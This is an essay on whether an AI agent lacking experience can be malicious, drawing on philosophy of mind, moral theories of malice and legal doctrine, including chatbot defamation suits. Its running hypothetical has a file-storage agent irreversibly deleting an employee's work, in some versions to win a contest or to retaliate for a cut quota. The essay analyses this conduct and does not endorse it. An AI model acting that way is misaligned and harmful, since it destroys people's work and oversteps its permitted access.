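# Can an artificial agent be malicious without subjective experience?

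## The question and the terms it uses

Malice means wanting another to come to harm. Moral philosophers treat it as a vice, and criminal law uses the word for a state of mind that some offences require. Both traditions developed with humans in mind, and in humans the wish to hurt usually comes with feelings such as hatred, envy or relish. Software agents now pursue goals and plan around the people they work with, but philosophers disagree about whether any of these agents feel anything. So it matters whether feeling is part of malice or only accompanies it in humans.

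### One deletion, five versions

Suppose an office puts an artificial agent in charge of its file storage. The agent is a program that monitors the disks, makes plans and carries them out without asking anyone first. One night it deletes the work of an employee, Ana, and no other copy exists. The deletion could have five different explanations.

- (A) A fault in the program erases the files. Nothing in the agent registers the loss.
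- (B) The disk is full. The agent deletes the files to free space, and it foresees that Ana will lose her work.
- (C) Ana has entered a contest that the agent's team wants to win. The agent deletes her work to make her withdraw.
- (D) The agent ranks outcomes in which Ana loses above outcomes in which she does not. It has nothing further to gain.
- (E) Ana earlier cut the agent's storage quota. The agent deletes her work because she did.

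Ana finds the same empty folder in every version, but the cause of the deletion differs, and changing the circumstances would reveal the difference. In version B, her files would survive if the agent had a second disk. In version C, they would survive if the organisers cancelled the contest. Neither change would save them in version D. In version E, they would have survived if she had left the quota alone. An engineer with the agent's logs and a test copy of the program could establish all of this without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

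Version A, the fault, is the easiest to judge. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) separates functional badness in AI, which covers defects and errors, from moral badness, and the fault is functional. The distinction can blur because people who see a mind in a system may treat its errors as a moral matter. If nothing in the agent represented Ana's loss, it had no ill will towards her, though she might well be furious with it.

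Version B matches a common account of how AI could do great damage without hostility. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an optimization process may favour harmful actions without hatred, emotion or conscious intention, because its decision criterion gives too little weight to the people affected. The agent that frees disk space correctly predicts what Ana will lose but gives that loss less weight than the space.

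In the other three versions, her loss is part of the agent's goal, and version D comes closest to the bare definition of malice. Would the verdict on version D change if the agent felt nothing, neither satisfaction when the files vanish nor resentment over the quota? Would it change for version E, where a human would be acting out of revenge?

### Experience and access

"Feels nothing" needs a more exact meaning, because "conscious" covers at least two things. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, Ned Block (1994) named them phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, and philosophers still use those names. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in the state. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. A state is access-conscious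 if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require the control of speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states.

We can at least imagine experience and access occurring separately. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess reliably whether a line there is horizontal or vertical. They cannot reason from that information or act on it unprompted, so on Block's assumptions they lack both experience of the line and access to it. Block then imagines a "super-blindsighter", who prompts himself and simply knows that there is an X in the blind area, much as some people just know which way north is. He can reason from the content of his visual state, but he has no experience of seeing the X. Experience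 without access is more familiar. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, that person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

Access consciousness requires fairly little of the storage agent. The agent is access conscious of Ana's loss if it can use the information that she will lose her work when choosing a plan, and can report that information when asked. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, allows that existing systems may already have some degree of access consciousness, because they seem able to report some of their internal states and partly control them. The dispute over malice, however, is about phenomenal consciousness.

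Writers on this question often use a third word, "sentience", in place of "experience", though it usually means something narrower. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses it to mean the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. An agent might in principle be capable only of experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as seeing a square. It would then be phenomenally conscious but not sentient. If some of the arguments that malice requires feeling are right, such an agent could not be malicious.

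Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness also doesn't settle which kind wanting belongs to. His standard examples of phenomenal states are sensations, and his standard examples of access-conscious states are thoughts, beliefs and desires. But he also says that thoughts and wants can involve experience.

### Definitions by role and definitions in logic

A functional definition identifies a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, and leaves out how it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple definition of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce anxiety, a belief that the body is damaged and a desire for the pain to stop. Pain also leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire interferes. By this definition, any state that plays this role in a creature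 is pain, whether the creature is made of nerve cells or silicon.

This definition explains pain in terms of belief and desire, which are also mental states and need definitions of their own. The philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, avoided this circularity by replacing each mental word with a variable. The definition then becomes the claim that there are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w as well as wincing or moaning. This sentence defines all the states at once without using any mental words. Malice will have to be defined the same way, since any account of it mentions desires, intentions and beliefs that make sense only together. In version D, for instance, the agent wants Ana to lose her work if it has a state that tends to make it delete her files when it believes that doing so will cause the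 loss and it has no stronger desire that conflicts.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on legal liability for AI agents, uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, as a tool for predicting what a system will do without looking inside it. It contrasts this with a thick sense, in which having a goal thwarted might feel like something. A functional definition falls between the two, because it refers to the inner states that cause the behaviour but leaves open what, if anything, those states feel like.

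Someone can define one mental state functionally without having to define every mental state that way. Block, for example, treats access consciousness as a functional notion but denies that phenomenal consciousness is one. In the same way, a philosopher could define malice by its functional role while holding that no such definition captures pain.

A logicist definition is written in a formal logic, with operators for belief, knowledge, desire and intention, so that a machine can prove whether it applies. It comes from a tradition of building agents that reason by inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, the designer gives such an agent its initial beliefs as logical formulas. The agent receives what it senses as further formulas, adjusts its beliefs by reasoning over the whole set, acts to secure its goals, and then senses again. Φ ⊢ φ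 means that the formula φ can be inferred from the set of formulas Φ. If φ stands for "this agent is malicious towards Ana" and Φ contains the definition and the facts of the case, a machine can check for malice by searching for a proof of φ from Φ.

Researchers have already put moral notions into this form. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalized the principle that governs when a person may do something with both good and bad effects, and used it to simulate scenarios. Bringsjord had earlier set out to find "formal structures that define evil", as Scientific American reported, and in 2005 his team created a computer character, E, to fit his working definition.

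A logicist definition of malice specifies which beliefs, desires and intentions an agent must have, but not what makes it true that a machine has a belief. A functional definition can specify that. Neither kind of definition includes a term for experience. According to the encyclopedia's entry on AI, subjective consciousness is also largely absent from the field's leading textbooks, perhaps because nobody has a formalism for it.

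### The philosophical zombie

Philosophers commonly use the idea of a philosophical zombie to ask whether a definition that omits experience leaves out something essential. A zombie is an imagined being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experience. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove but feels no pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains that the original zombie also had to match a human in every physical respect, because its purpose was to refute physicalism, the view that everything is physical. For the question about malice, a functional duplicate is enough, and it may be made of anything. Few people, if any, think that zombies exist, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can even coherently conceive of them.

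A zombie that ran the office's storage and deleted Ana's files as in version D would meet every functional and every logicist condition that a spiteful human clerk would meet. Anyone who calls the clerk malicious but not the zombie must therefore hold that malice has a felt component.

The storage agent is a much less complete duplicate than that. Véliz calls algorithms "a kind of functional moral zombie" because they resemble humans only in some of the tasks they perform. An artificial agent could therefore fall short of malice either because it lacks experience or because it lacks some of the functional states as well.

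### Belief, desire and intention

The usual starting point for identifying these functional states is the theory of action. Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) sets out the standard view, on which an event counts as an intentional action if certain mental states cause it in the right way. Contemporary philosophers mostly take these states to be beliefs, desires and intentions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes how Lagioia and Sartor apply this scheme to machines, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent's beliefs are its current awareness of the situation and what it can infer from it. Its desires motivate it and may conflict. Its intentions are the plans it adopts to fulfil desires. In version B, for example, the agent could desire both free space and intact files. Once it settles on deleting Ana's folder, it has an intention.

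With these notions the five versions separate as follows.

| Version | Foresees Ana's loss | Aims at her loss | Wants her loss for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fault) | No | No | No |
| B (disk space) | Yes | No | No |
| C (contest) | Yes | Yes, as a means | No |
| D (ranking) | Yes | Yes, as an end | Yes |
| E (quota) | Yes | Yes | Depends on the point of retaliating |

The last entry is open because retaliation can have different aims. The agent might seek only to return harm for harm, or it might be teaching Ana not to touch its quota again. In the second case, her loss is a means, as it is in the contest version. Moral philosophers and lawyers disagree about how many of these columns malice requires.

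### Malice, blame and being wronged

People often conflate three questions about the agent: whether it has the states that make up malice, whether anyone may blame it, and whether others can wrong it.

Whether an agent can be blamed depends on whether it is a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler points out that toddlers act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. A toddler could still want to hurt a brother. Véliz thinks the question matters in practice, because if AI systems are not moral agents, some person must answer for what they do. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* cites evidence that people who think a harm was intended may blame the AI itself as well as its developer, but this evidence doesn't establish whether they are right to blame the AI.

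Whether anyone can wrong the agent depends on whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. Semler allows that, if patienthood requires consciousness, something without consciousness could be a moral agent but not a moral patient. Some theories of welfare do not require consciousness. On a desire-based theory, a being fares well when its desires are satisfied, and *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that under theories of this type an irreversible change to a system's memories and commitments may harm it, even if nobody knows whether it has experience. In the quota version, whether Ana wronged the agent by cutting its quota is a separate question from whether the agent wants her to come to harm.

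### The two arguments

The case for malice without experience runs:

1. To be malicious is to have certain desires, intentions and beliefs concerning harm to another.
2. Desires, intentions and beliefs are functional states: what makes a state one of them is the role it plays.
3. A machine can have states that play these roles without having any experience.
4. Therefore a machine without experience can be malicious.

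Much of the support for the second premise comes from Semler, who goes through beliefs, desires and intentions in turn and argues that none of them needs to feel like anything. She is arguing that moral agency is possible without consciousness, and malice is not her subject. On the third premise, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. Language agents are programs that store observations and plans as sentences and use a language model to act on them. Someone can accept the third premise and still think that a full functional duplicate of a human would have to be conscious, because the premise requires only that a machine might have the few states malice needs without having experience.

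The case against runs:

1. An agent is malicious only if it has every component of malice.
2. At least one component of malice cannot exist unfelt.
3. An agent without phenomenal consciousness lacks whatever cannot exist unfelt.
4. Therefore an agent without phenomenal consciousness cannot be malicious.

A defender of this argument needs only one such component and can grant the machine all the rest. The component could be desire. Véliz writes that a robot helping someone with heavy groceries cannot desire to relieve the person's arms, because "it has no desires" and no idea how aching arms feel. It could also be the understanding of harm. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having experienced pain. She too is writing about moral agency, but her point also applies to malice if malice requires understanding the harm one wants. A third possibility is intention.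 *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) treats the falsehoods of current AI systems as unintentional and expects deliberate lying from conscious systems that approach genuine intentionality.

Hostility may also be part of malice. A human clerk who deleted Ana's work over a quota would do it out of resentment. Someone who thinks that this resentment is part of the malice, and that resentment must be felt, will deny that the agent in version E is malicious, however closely its planning matches the clerk's.

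## What moral philosophers mean by malice

Some philosophers include a feeling, such as resentment, hatred or pleasure, in their definition of malice. Others define it as a desire or a stance towards the victim, which such feelings usually accompany.

### Pleasure as aim or by-product

Pleasure is central to David Hume's account of malice. In *Of malice and envy*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he first describes malice as "a joy in the sufferings and miseries of others" who have done us no injury. He then defines it as the desire that goes with this joy, "the unprovok'd desire of producing evil to another", which the malicious person has "in order to reap a pleasure from the comparison".

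Hume thinks that people judge most things by contrast rather than by their own value. If a man heats one hand and cools the other, the same water will feel cold to the heated hand and hot to the cooled one. People judge their own happiness in the same way. Another person's pain is painful to witness, but it also makes our own situation look better, and when that contrast outweighs the pain, we enjoy the sight. Envy comes from the same habit, because someone else's enjoyment makes our own look smaller.

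Hume's definition involves feeling in two ways, because the malicious person enjoys the misery of others and also aims at that enjoyment. An agent that feels nothing cannot be malicious in this sense, unless pleasure turns out to be a functional state. Version D would not fit the definition in any case, because the storage agent simply ranks Ana's loss above her success and has nothing further to gain, not even a favorable comparison with her.

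Hume later described something closer to version D. Orsi's *Hume and the Guise of the Bad* quotes a passage from the second *Enquiry* about an "absolutely malicious" creature whose wishes are constantly contrary to the good of mankind. This creature would presumably find misery attractive without needing a comparison. Hume doubted that such malice had ever existed in a human being. But he described even this creature as having feelings, since it regards misery with pleasure and happiness with uneasiness.

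Arthur Schopenhauer thought that disinterested malice was common. Hassan (2024) explains in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* that Schopenhauer traced human conduct to three basic incentives. Egoism is the desire for one's own wellbeing, compassion is the desire for another's wellbeing, and malice is the desire for another's misfortune. An extreme egoist helps nobody and will harm anyone for personal gain. A malicious person needs no such gain and follows the maxim "Harm everyone to the extent that you can".

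Hassan separates egoism from malice with a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells participants to give what they believe are painful electric shocks to a person in another room. An egoist and a malicious participant both obey. If they later learn that the person was an actor who felt no pain, only the malicious one is disappointed. A similar test would work on the storage agent. Suppose the folder it deleted was a decoy and Ana's work is safe elsewhere. In version B the agent stops because it has its free space. In version C it stops as long as Ana has withdrawn from the contest. In version D it searches for the real files. The agent's logs would show this renewed search whether or not the agent felt disappointed.

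Schopenhauer also wrote that the malicious person takes pleasure in causing another's pain, which invites the objection that malice is a form of egoism. Hassan replies by adapting the philosopher Joseph Butler's defence of kindness. Butler argued that people enjoy helping others only if they already care how those others fare, so the enjoyment is a by-product of helping and not its aim. Likewise, Hassan argues, someone who enjoys another's suffering must already have wanted it. Hume reverses this order. He thinks the comparison pleases us first, and the desire to cause harm grows out of that pleasure. Whether malice requires experience depends partly on who is right. If the desire comes first, someone can be malicious before feeling any pleasure, so a definition of malice can leave pleasure out.

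Schopenhauer also connected malice with feeling because he held that malicious people suffer from intense, unsatisfied striving and hurt others to relieve it. The philosopher Julian Young concluded that malice, at least in Schopenhauer's main work, is a disguised egoism, because the victim's pain serves to reduce the tormentor's own. Hassan replies that suffering can cause malice even if malice doesn't aim to relieve it. In Hassan's account, a person lashes out, finds some relief, and over time comes to want others' pain whether or not it brings relief. He admits that Schopenhauer never explained this change in detail.

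If Hassan's reading is correct, inner suffering explains how humans become malicious, and a machine might acquire the same desire in another way, such as through training. Schopenhauer would have disagreed, because he thought all willing involves suffering. But his claim that every malicious person suffers is weak. He would say that a cheerful torturer's cheerfulness is superficial, which, as Hassan points out, makes the claim impossible to refute.

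### Opposition to the good

Two recent definitions of malice are based on opposition rather than pleasure. One is Robert Adams's, reported in Baehr's *Epistemic Malevolence* (2010), which defines malice as "opposition to the good for its own sake", meaning that the person does not oppose the good merely to reach some further goal. This definition mirrors Adams's theory of virtue. In *A theory of virtue* (2010), a short summary of his book, Adams describes virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", in attitude as well as act. According to Ben Bradley's review of *A Theory of Virtue*, being for something means being disposed to favour it in "action, desire, emotion or feeling". If being against something works the same way, desire and action are enough for malice, even without feeling.

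Jason Baehr calls the same trait malevolence, and describes it as an opposition to the good that is "robustly volitional, active, and 'personally deep'". It is volitional because it involves the will, in the form of hostility or contempt; a mere preference, or a belief that the good should be opposed, is not enough. It is active because it tends to lead to real attempts to undermine or destroy the good. It is deep because it reflects what the person fundamentally cares about, so she cannot easily give it up.

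These conditions make version D a harder case for Baehr than it is for Adams. The agent acts on its ranking, but the ranking is a preference, and Baehr says that a mere preference is not enough. A program without experience could be hostile if hostility is a settled readiness to work against Ana, but not if hostility has to be felt. Baehr does not list feeling among his three conditions, though he assumes that a malevolent person's emotions run strongly against whatever she opposes.

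Baehr also rejects Adams's requirement that the opposition be non-instrumental. He replaces it with the idea of making someone an enemy, for which he coins the verb "enemize", and supports this with two cases. In the first, Jones is my enemy and Smith is his close friend. I have nothing else against Smith, but to hurt Jones I make Smith my enemy too, and my opposition to him becomes personal and deep. In the second, a soldier who loves his country becomes deeply and personally opposed to the enemy troops, although he would have nothing against them if there were no war. Baehr thinks both attitudes might be malevolent even though both are instrumental.

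A defender of Adams could ask what would happen if Jones died or the war ended. Hostility that disappeared at once would hardly have been deep, while hostility that persisted would have become hostility for its own sake, whatever started it. This reply does not settle every case, since I would still oppose Smith only because of Jones while Jones lives, but it makes the examples less decisive than they first look. The dispute matters for version C, where the agent deletes Ana's work to win a contest. The agent is not malicious on Adams's definition, but it could be on Baehr's, provided it had made Ana an enemy, for instance by obstructing her in matters unrelated to that folder.

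Baehr also distinguishes malevolence by its target. He calls it personal when it targets the wellbeing of particular people, and impersonal when it targets something abstract, such as goodness itself. His example of the impersonal kind is Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good". Someone who opposes goodness itself seems committed to opposing even his own good, but Baehr replies that he may not notice this, or may oppose only one kind of good, such as generosity. The storage agent's malice, if it has any, would be personal.

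Baehr concludes that malevolence depends on whether the agent believes the thing it opposes is good, not on whether it really is. Baseless hatred of a real good seems malicious, but Baehr imagines a man whose community has taught him, with apparently good evidence, that some genuine good is harmful. He fights it fiercely, and we would call him mistaken, not malevolent. We would call someone malevolent, however, if he fought something bad that he reasonably believed was good. So if the storage agent deleted Ana's folder because it had strong but misleading evidence that the files would corrupt the rest of her work, it would not be malevolent towards her.

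This condition is demanding for a machine because the agent must register that keeping the work is good for Ana, which takes more than ranking her loss highly. Baehr allows one exception, "hardened malevolence", in which years of hating someone have destroyed all sense of that person's worth. The exception would not cover an agent that has pursued Ana's loss since it began operating and has never had a notion of her good.

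### Malice and its neighbours

The five versions of the deletion help separate malice from attitudes that resemble it. Thomas Hurka's *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2009) treats vices as inappropriate attitudes to other goods and evils. It classes malice as a pure vice, callousness as a vice of indifference, and selfishness as a vice of disproportion. An agent that gave Ana's loss no weight would be callous. In version B, the agent gives her loss some weight but less than it gives disk space, so its fault is disproportion. The agent doesn't want her to lose anything in either case.

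Version C corresponds to Schopenhauer's egoism, since the loss is only a means, although the agent is serving its team and not itself.

Definitions of malice disagree about revenge, as in version E. Hume's malice is unprovoked, so an agent that harms Ana because she cut its quota is not malicious in his sense, even if it wants nothing beyond the harm. Orsi also distinguishes Humean malice from wanting someone to be miserable because you hate them. Schopenhauer listed vengefulness among the vices that spring from malice, though he later traced revenge partly to pride or vanity, as Hassan notes. Baehr names revenge as one of the usual motives for malevolence. A definition that excludes provoked harm would therefore leave out one of the most familiar examples of human malice.

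Spite, in ordinary use, means harming someone even when one loses something by doing so. The agent in version D would be spiteful if it gave up half its own storage to destroy Ana's files. Schopenhauer thought that malicious people do accept such losses. How much an agent will give up to cause harm also measures how strongly it wants the harm, regardless of how the wanting feels.

Schopenhauer places cruelty at the extreme end of a scale that begins with teasing and petty criticism. It consists of inflicting severe suffering, so deleting a folder would rarely qualify. He used the term "theoretical cruelty" for Schadenfreude, which is enjoying others' misfortunes, whether or not one caused them.

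Pleasure is part of the ordinary meaning of sadism, so an agent incapable of pleasure cannot be a sadist, but it might still be malicious. Baehr doubts that enjoying harm is sufficient for malevolence. He imagines a demon that fills people's minds with false beliefs purely for its own amusement. The demon is perverse, but it may not regard its victims' good as an enemy. If it doesn't, its attitude is not adversarial enough to be malevolent. Baehr would call the demon a paradigm of malevolence if it acted from spite, anger or hatred. That demon would still be driven by emotion, so the example separates malice from pleasure but not from emotion in general.

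### Can anyone want harm as such?

According to an old theory of desire, we desire things only "under the guise of the good", meaning that whatever we want seems good to us in some way. If so, anyone who appears to want harm as such must really want something else, such as relief or a sense of power, which casts doubt on the idea of malice.

Immanuel Kant held that only a devil could do wrong because it is wrong. In his view, humans always act from either the moral law or self-love. The classic counterexample is Augustine's account of his own youth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), he reported that he once stole some pears solely to do something wrong. His theft is not quite malice, since he wanted to do wrong and not to hurt the owner of the tree. But Kant's two incentives also rule out disinterested malice, which may be why Schopenhauer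 insisted that humans can be "devilish".

Orsi sorts the modern answers into three positions. Negationists hold that people who think they want the bad because it is bad are wrong about their own desires. Parasitists hold that such desires are possible, but only in someone who normally avoids the bad. At-face-valuists accept these desires as they appear and see no special limit on what a creature can want. A parasitist would have trouble accepting such a desire in version D if the agent had never shown ordinary concern for people, because the desire would not depart from its usual motives.

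Orsi places Hume with the at-face-valuists. On this reading, pleasure causes the desire by making another's misery attractive, but the joy is directed at the misery itself. Orsi concedes that the later desire to produce misery in order to enjoy the comparison is self-interested, but says it could not arise without the earlier joy.

Baehr states the puzzle in terms of opposition. To oppose something, it seems, one must regard it as bad, but the malevolent person opposes what she regards as good. He offers four ways in which she can do both without confusion:

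- She may call a thing good and also think it worthy of destruction, which are not strictly contrary descriptions.
- She may use two standards, and judge a group's wellbeing to be morally good but politically bad.
- She may acknowledge in an abstract way that something is good while experiencing it as bad.
- She may see it as good in one respect and bad in another, as when a rival's success is good for his happiness and bad for hers.

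Only the third of these mentions experience. The fourth is easy to state for the storage agent, which could represent Ana's success as good for her and still place it low in its own ranking. There is no contradiction if the agent records her interests separately from its own goals.

Keeping two records does not, however, show that the agent desires anything. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, defends the "guise of the good" view that a desired object seems good to whoever desires it, but she denies that this seeming is a belief. She uses Gary Watson's example of an exhausted mother who momentarily wants to drown her screaming baby in its bath. The mother does not believe that drowning the child would be good, and the thought horrifies her, but something about it strikes her as good at that moment. On this account, people can want what they firmly believe to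 be bad, so the guise of the good does not rule out malice.

Hawkins's account of desire raises a difficulty for machines. She takes desire to be an elementary form of evaluative experience, and she cites Warren Quinn's contrast between acting because one sees something good in an action and finding oneself with an unintelligible urge. A critic could say that the ranking in version D is only an unintelligible urge. The reply would have to be that "seeming good" is itself a functional role, which a state fills by presenting an outcome as worth pursuing and making sense of the actions that follow. Hawkins makes this reply easier by accepting that seeming good cannot require the concept "good", because toddlers want things before they have that concept.

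### Evil without malice or pleasure

Theorists of evil have argued over the same motives, although they reserve the word "evil" for the gravest cases, which would exclude the loss of Ana's folder. Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as "wrong acts that are pleasurable for their doer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two counterexamples from his critics. A serial killer who tortures his victims without enjoying it still seems to do evil, while someone who enjoys telling a white lie does not. Both counterexamples are persuasive, but the killer is a conscious human being, so his case shows only that evil does not need pleasure. It leaves open whether evil needs some other kind of experience.

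Todd Calder replaces pleasure with desire. He thinks that to do evil, an agent must desire someone's significant harm, or something that cannot happen without that harm, for an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if the world would be worse with both the goal achieved and the harm done than with neither. The agent need not desire the harm for its own sake, so a grave enough version of C would meet this condition. Calder also considers a man who cannot help feeling pleasure at other people's pain and is horrified by that pleasure. He argues that we should pity this man because he does not endorse the feeling or want to have it.

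Claudia Card goes furthest in removing motives from the definition of evil. She defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", partly to direct attention to the suffering of victims. This definition does not require malice, hatred or pleasure. It could cover version B, where the agent foresees the loss but does not want it, if the harm were intolerable and the agent were responsible for it. But it cannot serve as a definition of malice, because an agent that merely accepts a harm bears its victim no ill will.

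### What a definition without experience must cover

Anyone defining malice so that it doesn't require subjective experience has to decide which of the following components to keep and what would count as having each one.

| Component | Who includes it | What an agent without experience would need |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for another's harm | Hume, Schopenhauer | A state that directs its plans towards the harm |
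| Harm wanted for its own sake | Schopenhauer and Adams, but not Baehr | A desire that persists when the harm serves no other goal |
| Awareness of what is good for the victim | Baehr | A representation of the victim's interests, separate from its own ranking |
| Active opposition | Baehr | A tendency to attempt the harm when it can |
| Depth | Baehr | A goal that is central to its planning and hard to dislodge |
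| Hostility or enmity | Baehr | A broad readiness to work against the victim; if hostility must be felt, the definition has to give it up |
| Absence of provocation | Hume | A desire that no injury by the victim has caused |
| Pleasure in the harm | Hume; Steiner, for evil | A functional state that counts as pleasure; if there is none, the definition has to give pleasure up |

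## What the law means by malice

English and American lawyers removed most of these components from malice long ago. In law, a defendant can act with malice without hating, resenting or even knowing the victim. This seems to support defining malice without reference to feeling, but how strongly depends on why lawyers dropped the requirement of ill will and where they kept it.

### Malice without ill will

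The best-known definition comes from *Bromage v Prosser*, an English slander case of 1825. Mr Justice Bayley said that malice ordinarily means ill will against a person, but in law it means "a wrongful act, done intentionally, without just cause or excuse". One of his examples was a man who poisons a fishery without knowing who owns it. The man acts with malice in law, even though he can hardly bear a grudge against an owner he doesn't know.

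Bayley's definition requires neither feeling nor a wish to harm, so the storage agent's reason for deleting Ana's files hardly matters. If the deletion was wrongful and the agent meant to delete the files, versions B to E are all malicious, even though the agent in version B only wanted disk space.

Murder requires "malice aforethought". In the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone described this as "not so properly spite or malevolence to the deceased in particular" as an evil design in general. Malice is express when the killer deliberately intends to kill. It is implied when, for example, someone fires into an occupied house without caring who dies. American courts have traditionally recognised four forms: intent to kill, intent to cause serious injury, extreme recklessness with human life, and killing in the course of another serious crime. English law now requires an intention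 to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. A jury may find that intention if the defendant knew that death or such harm was virtually certain.

A person who kills out of love can still act with malice aforethought. In *R v Inglis* (2010), the English Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction of a mother who had killed her brain-damaged son to end what she saw as his suffering. Strong feeling can also count against a finding of malice. Medieval juries distinguished killers who lay in wait from those who killed in the heat of a brawl, and a killer who loses control after grave provocation may be guilty only of manslaughter.

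For lesser offences, the leading English case is *R v Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money inside, and the escaping gas partly asphyxiated a woman next door. The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. The appeal court quashed the conviction because malice requires that the defendant intended that kind of harm, or foresaw that it might happen and took the risk anyway, not general wickedness. An engineer could use the storage agent's logs to check what it foresaw, but under this test version B would be malicious too.

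Under the doctrine of transferred malice, a person who means to harm one victim but harms another can be guilty of maliciously harming the second. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at one person and wounded a woman standing nearby. The court upheld his conviction for maliciously wounding her, although he had nothing against her. The transfer works only between harms of the same kind. Pembliton, who threw a stone at some people in 1874 and broke a window, escaped conviction for malicious damage because the jury had not found that he intended or foresaw the damage. In a 1997 House of Lords judgment, Lord Mustill thought the doctrine had no sound intellectual basis and traced it to an outdated idea of general malevolence. The doctrine is better understood as a rule about liability than as a description of what Latimer wanted.

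### Where spite still matters

Ill will in the ordinary sense still decides some cases. Bayley called it "malice in fact" and held that it still mattered when someone makes a damaging statement on an occasion that the law protects, such as giving an honest reference. The House of Lords refined the test in *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974), where Lord Diplock held that a speaker loses the protection if his dominant motive is a desire to injure. Knowing that the words will injure is not enough if he is speaking from a sense of duty. This distinction between desire and knowledge is close to the difference between versions B and D.

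Spite can also turn a lawful activity into an unlawful one. In *Christie v Davey* (1893), a man who disliked the music lessons next door beat trays and banged on the wall during them. The judge ordered him to stop because he was making the noise to annoy, and added that he would have taken a different view of innocent noise. In malicious prosecution, by contrast, malice covers any improper purpose, so someone who brings a baseless charge to extract money may be liable without bearing a grudge.

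In all these cases the judges looked for a purpose. Evidence of hatred may help to prove one, but a neighbour who banged trays coldly, solely to ruin the lessons, would presumably have lost too.

### "Actual malice" in libel

In US libel law, "actual malice" means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is. It does not mean spite, and the law professor Eugene Volokh said in a conversation published by Lawfare that it "is not actually malice". In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official suing for libel must prove actual malice, and overturned an award to a city commissioner in Alabama over errors in a civil rights advertisement. Later rulings extended the requirement to public figures and explained that a reckless publisher is one who in fact has serious doubts about the truth.

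An editor who knowingly prints a falsehood about a senator to sell papers has actual malice even if he admires the senator, but he lacks it if he believes the story, however much he loathes the senator. Spite is still useful as evidence, since a motive to defame may suggest that the publisher knew the story was false. Private citizens often don't have to prove actual malice. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, those who can prove actual injury need to show only negligence, which for AI might mean a carelessly designed program.

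### Whose malice, when a chatbot errs?

When a chatbot makes a false statement about a public figure, courts have to decide whose knowledge counts when they assess malice. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he supplied, but then produced a summary saying that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025.

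According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had shown no fault by OpenAI, and he conceded that he had suffered no damage. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her finding on actual malice, that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. Knowing that the system sometimes makes things up was not enough. Walters had also based his argument on the company's knowledge. He argued, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's "proclivity to invent lies" and left it online.

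*Can AI Defame?*, a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the defence that hallucinations involve no human choice and so cannot meet the actual malice standard. If courts accept that, a company could escape liability because none of its staff knew about a particular falsehood, regardless of what the program registered.

The activist Robby Starbuck brought a stronger case against Google. He alleged that its AI tools had produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and a shooting conviction. He also said he had warned the company, first on social media and then in letters that its legal department received before any of those statements appeared. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit. To win, Starbuck must still "bring home" actual malice to the people at Google responsible for the publication,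 not just to the organisation as a whole.

Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's own output, alleging that it had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh doubted that such output was evidence of anything and wrote that actual malice concerns the company, not the AI. Judge Adams let the allegation stand for the time being, because a Delaware complaint needs only to describe something possible. She treated the output as possible evidence of the intentions of the chatbot's makers, and did not consider whether the chatbot had intentions of its own.

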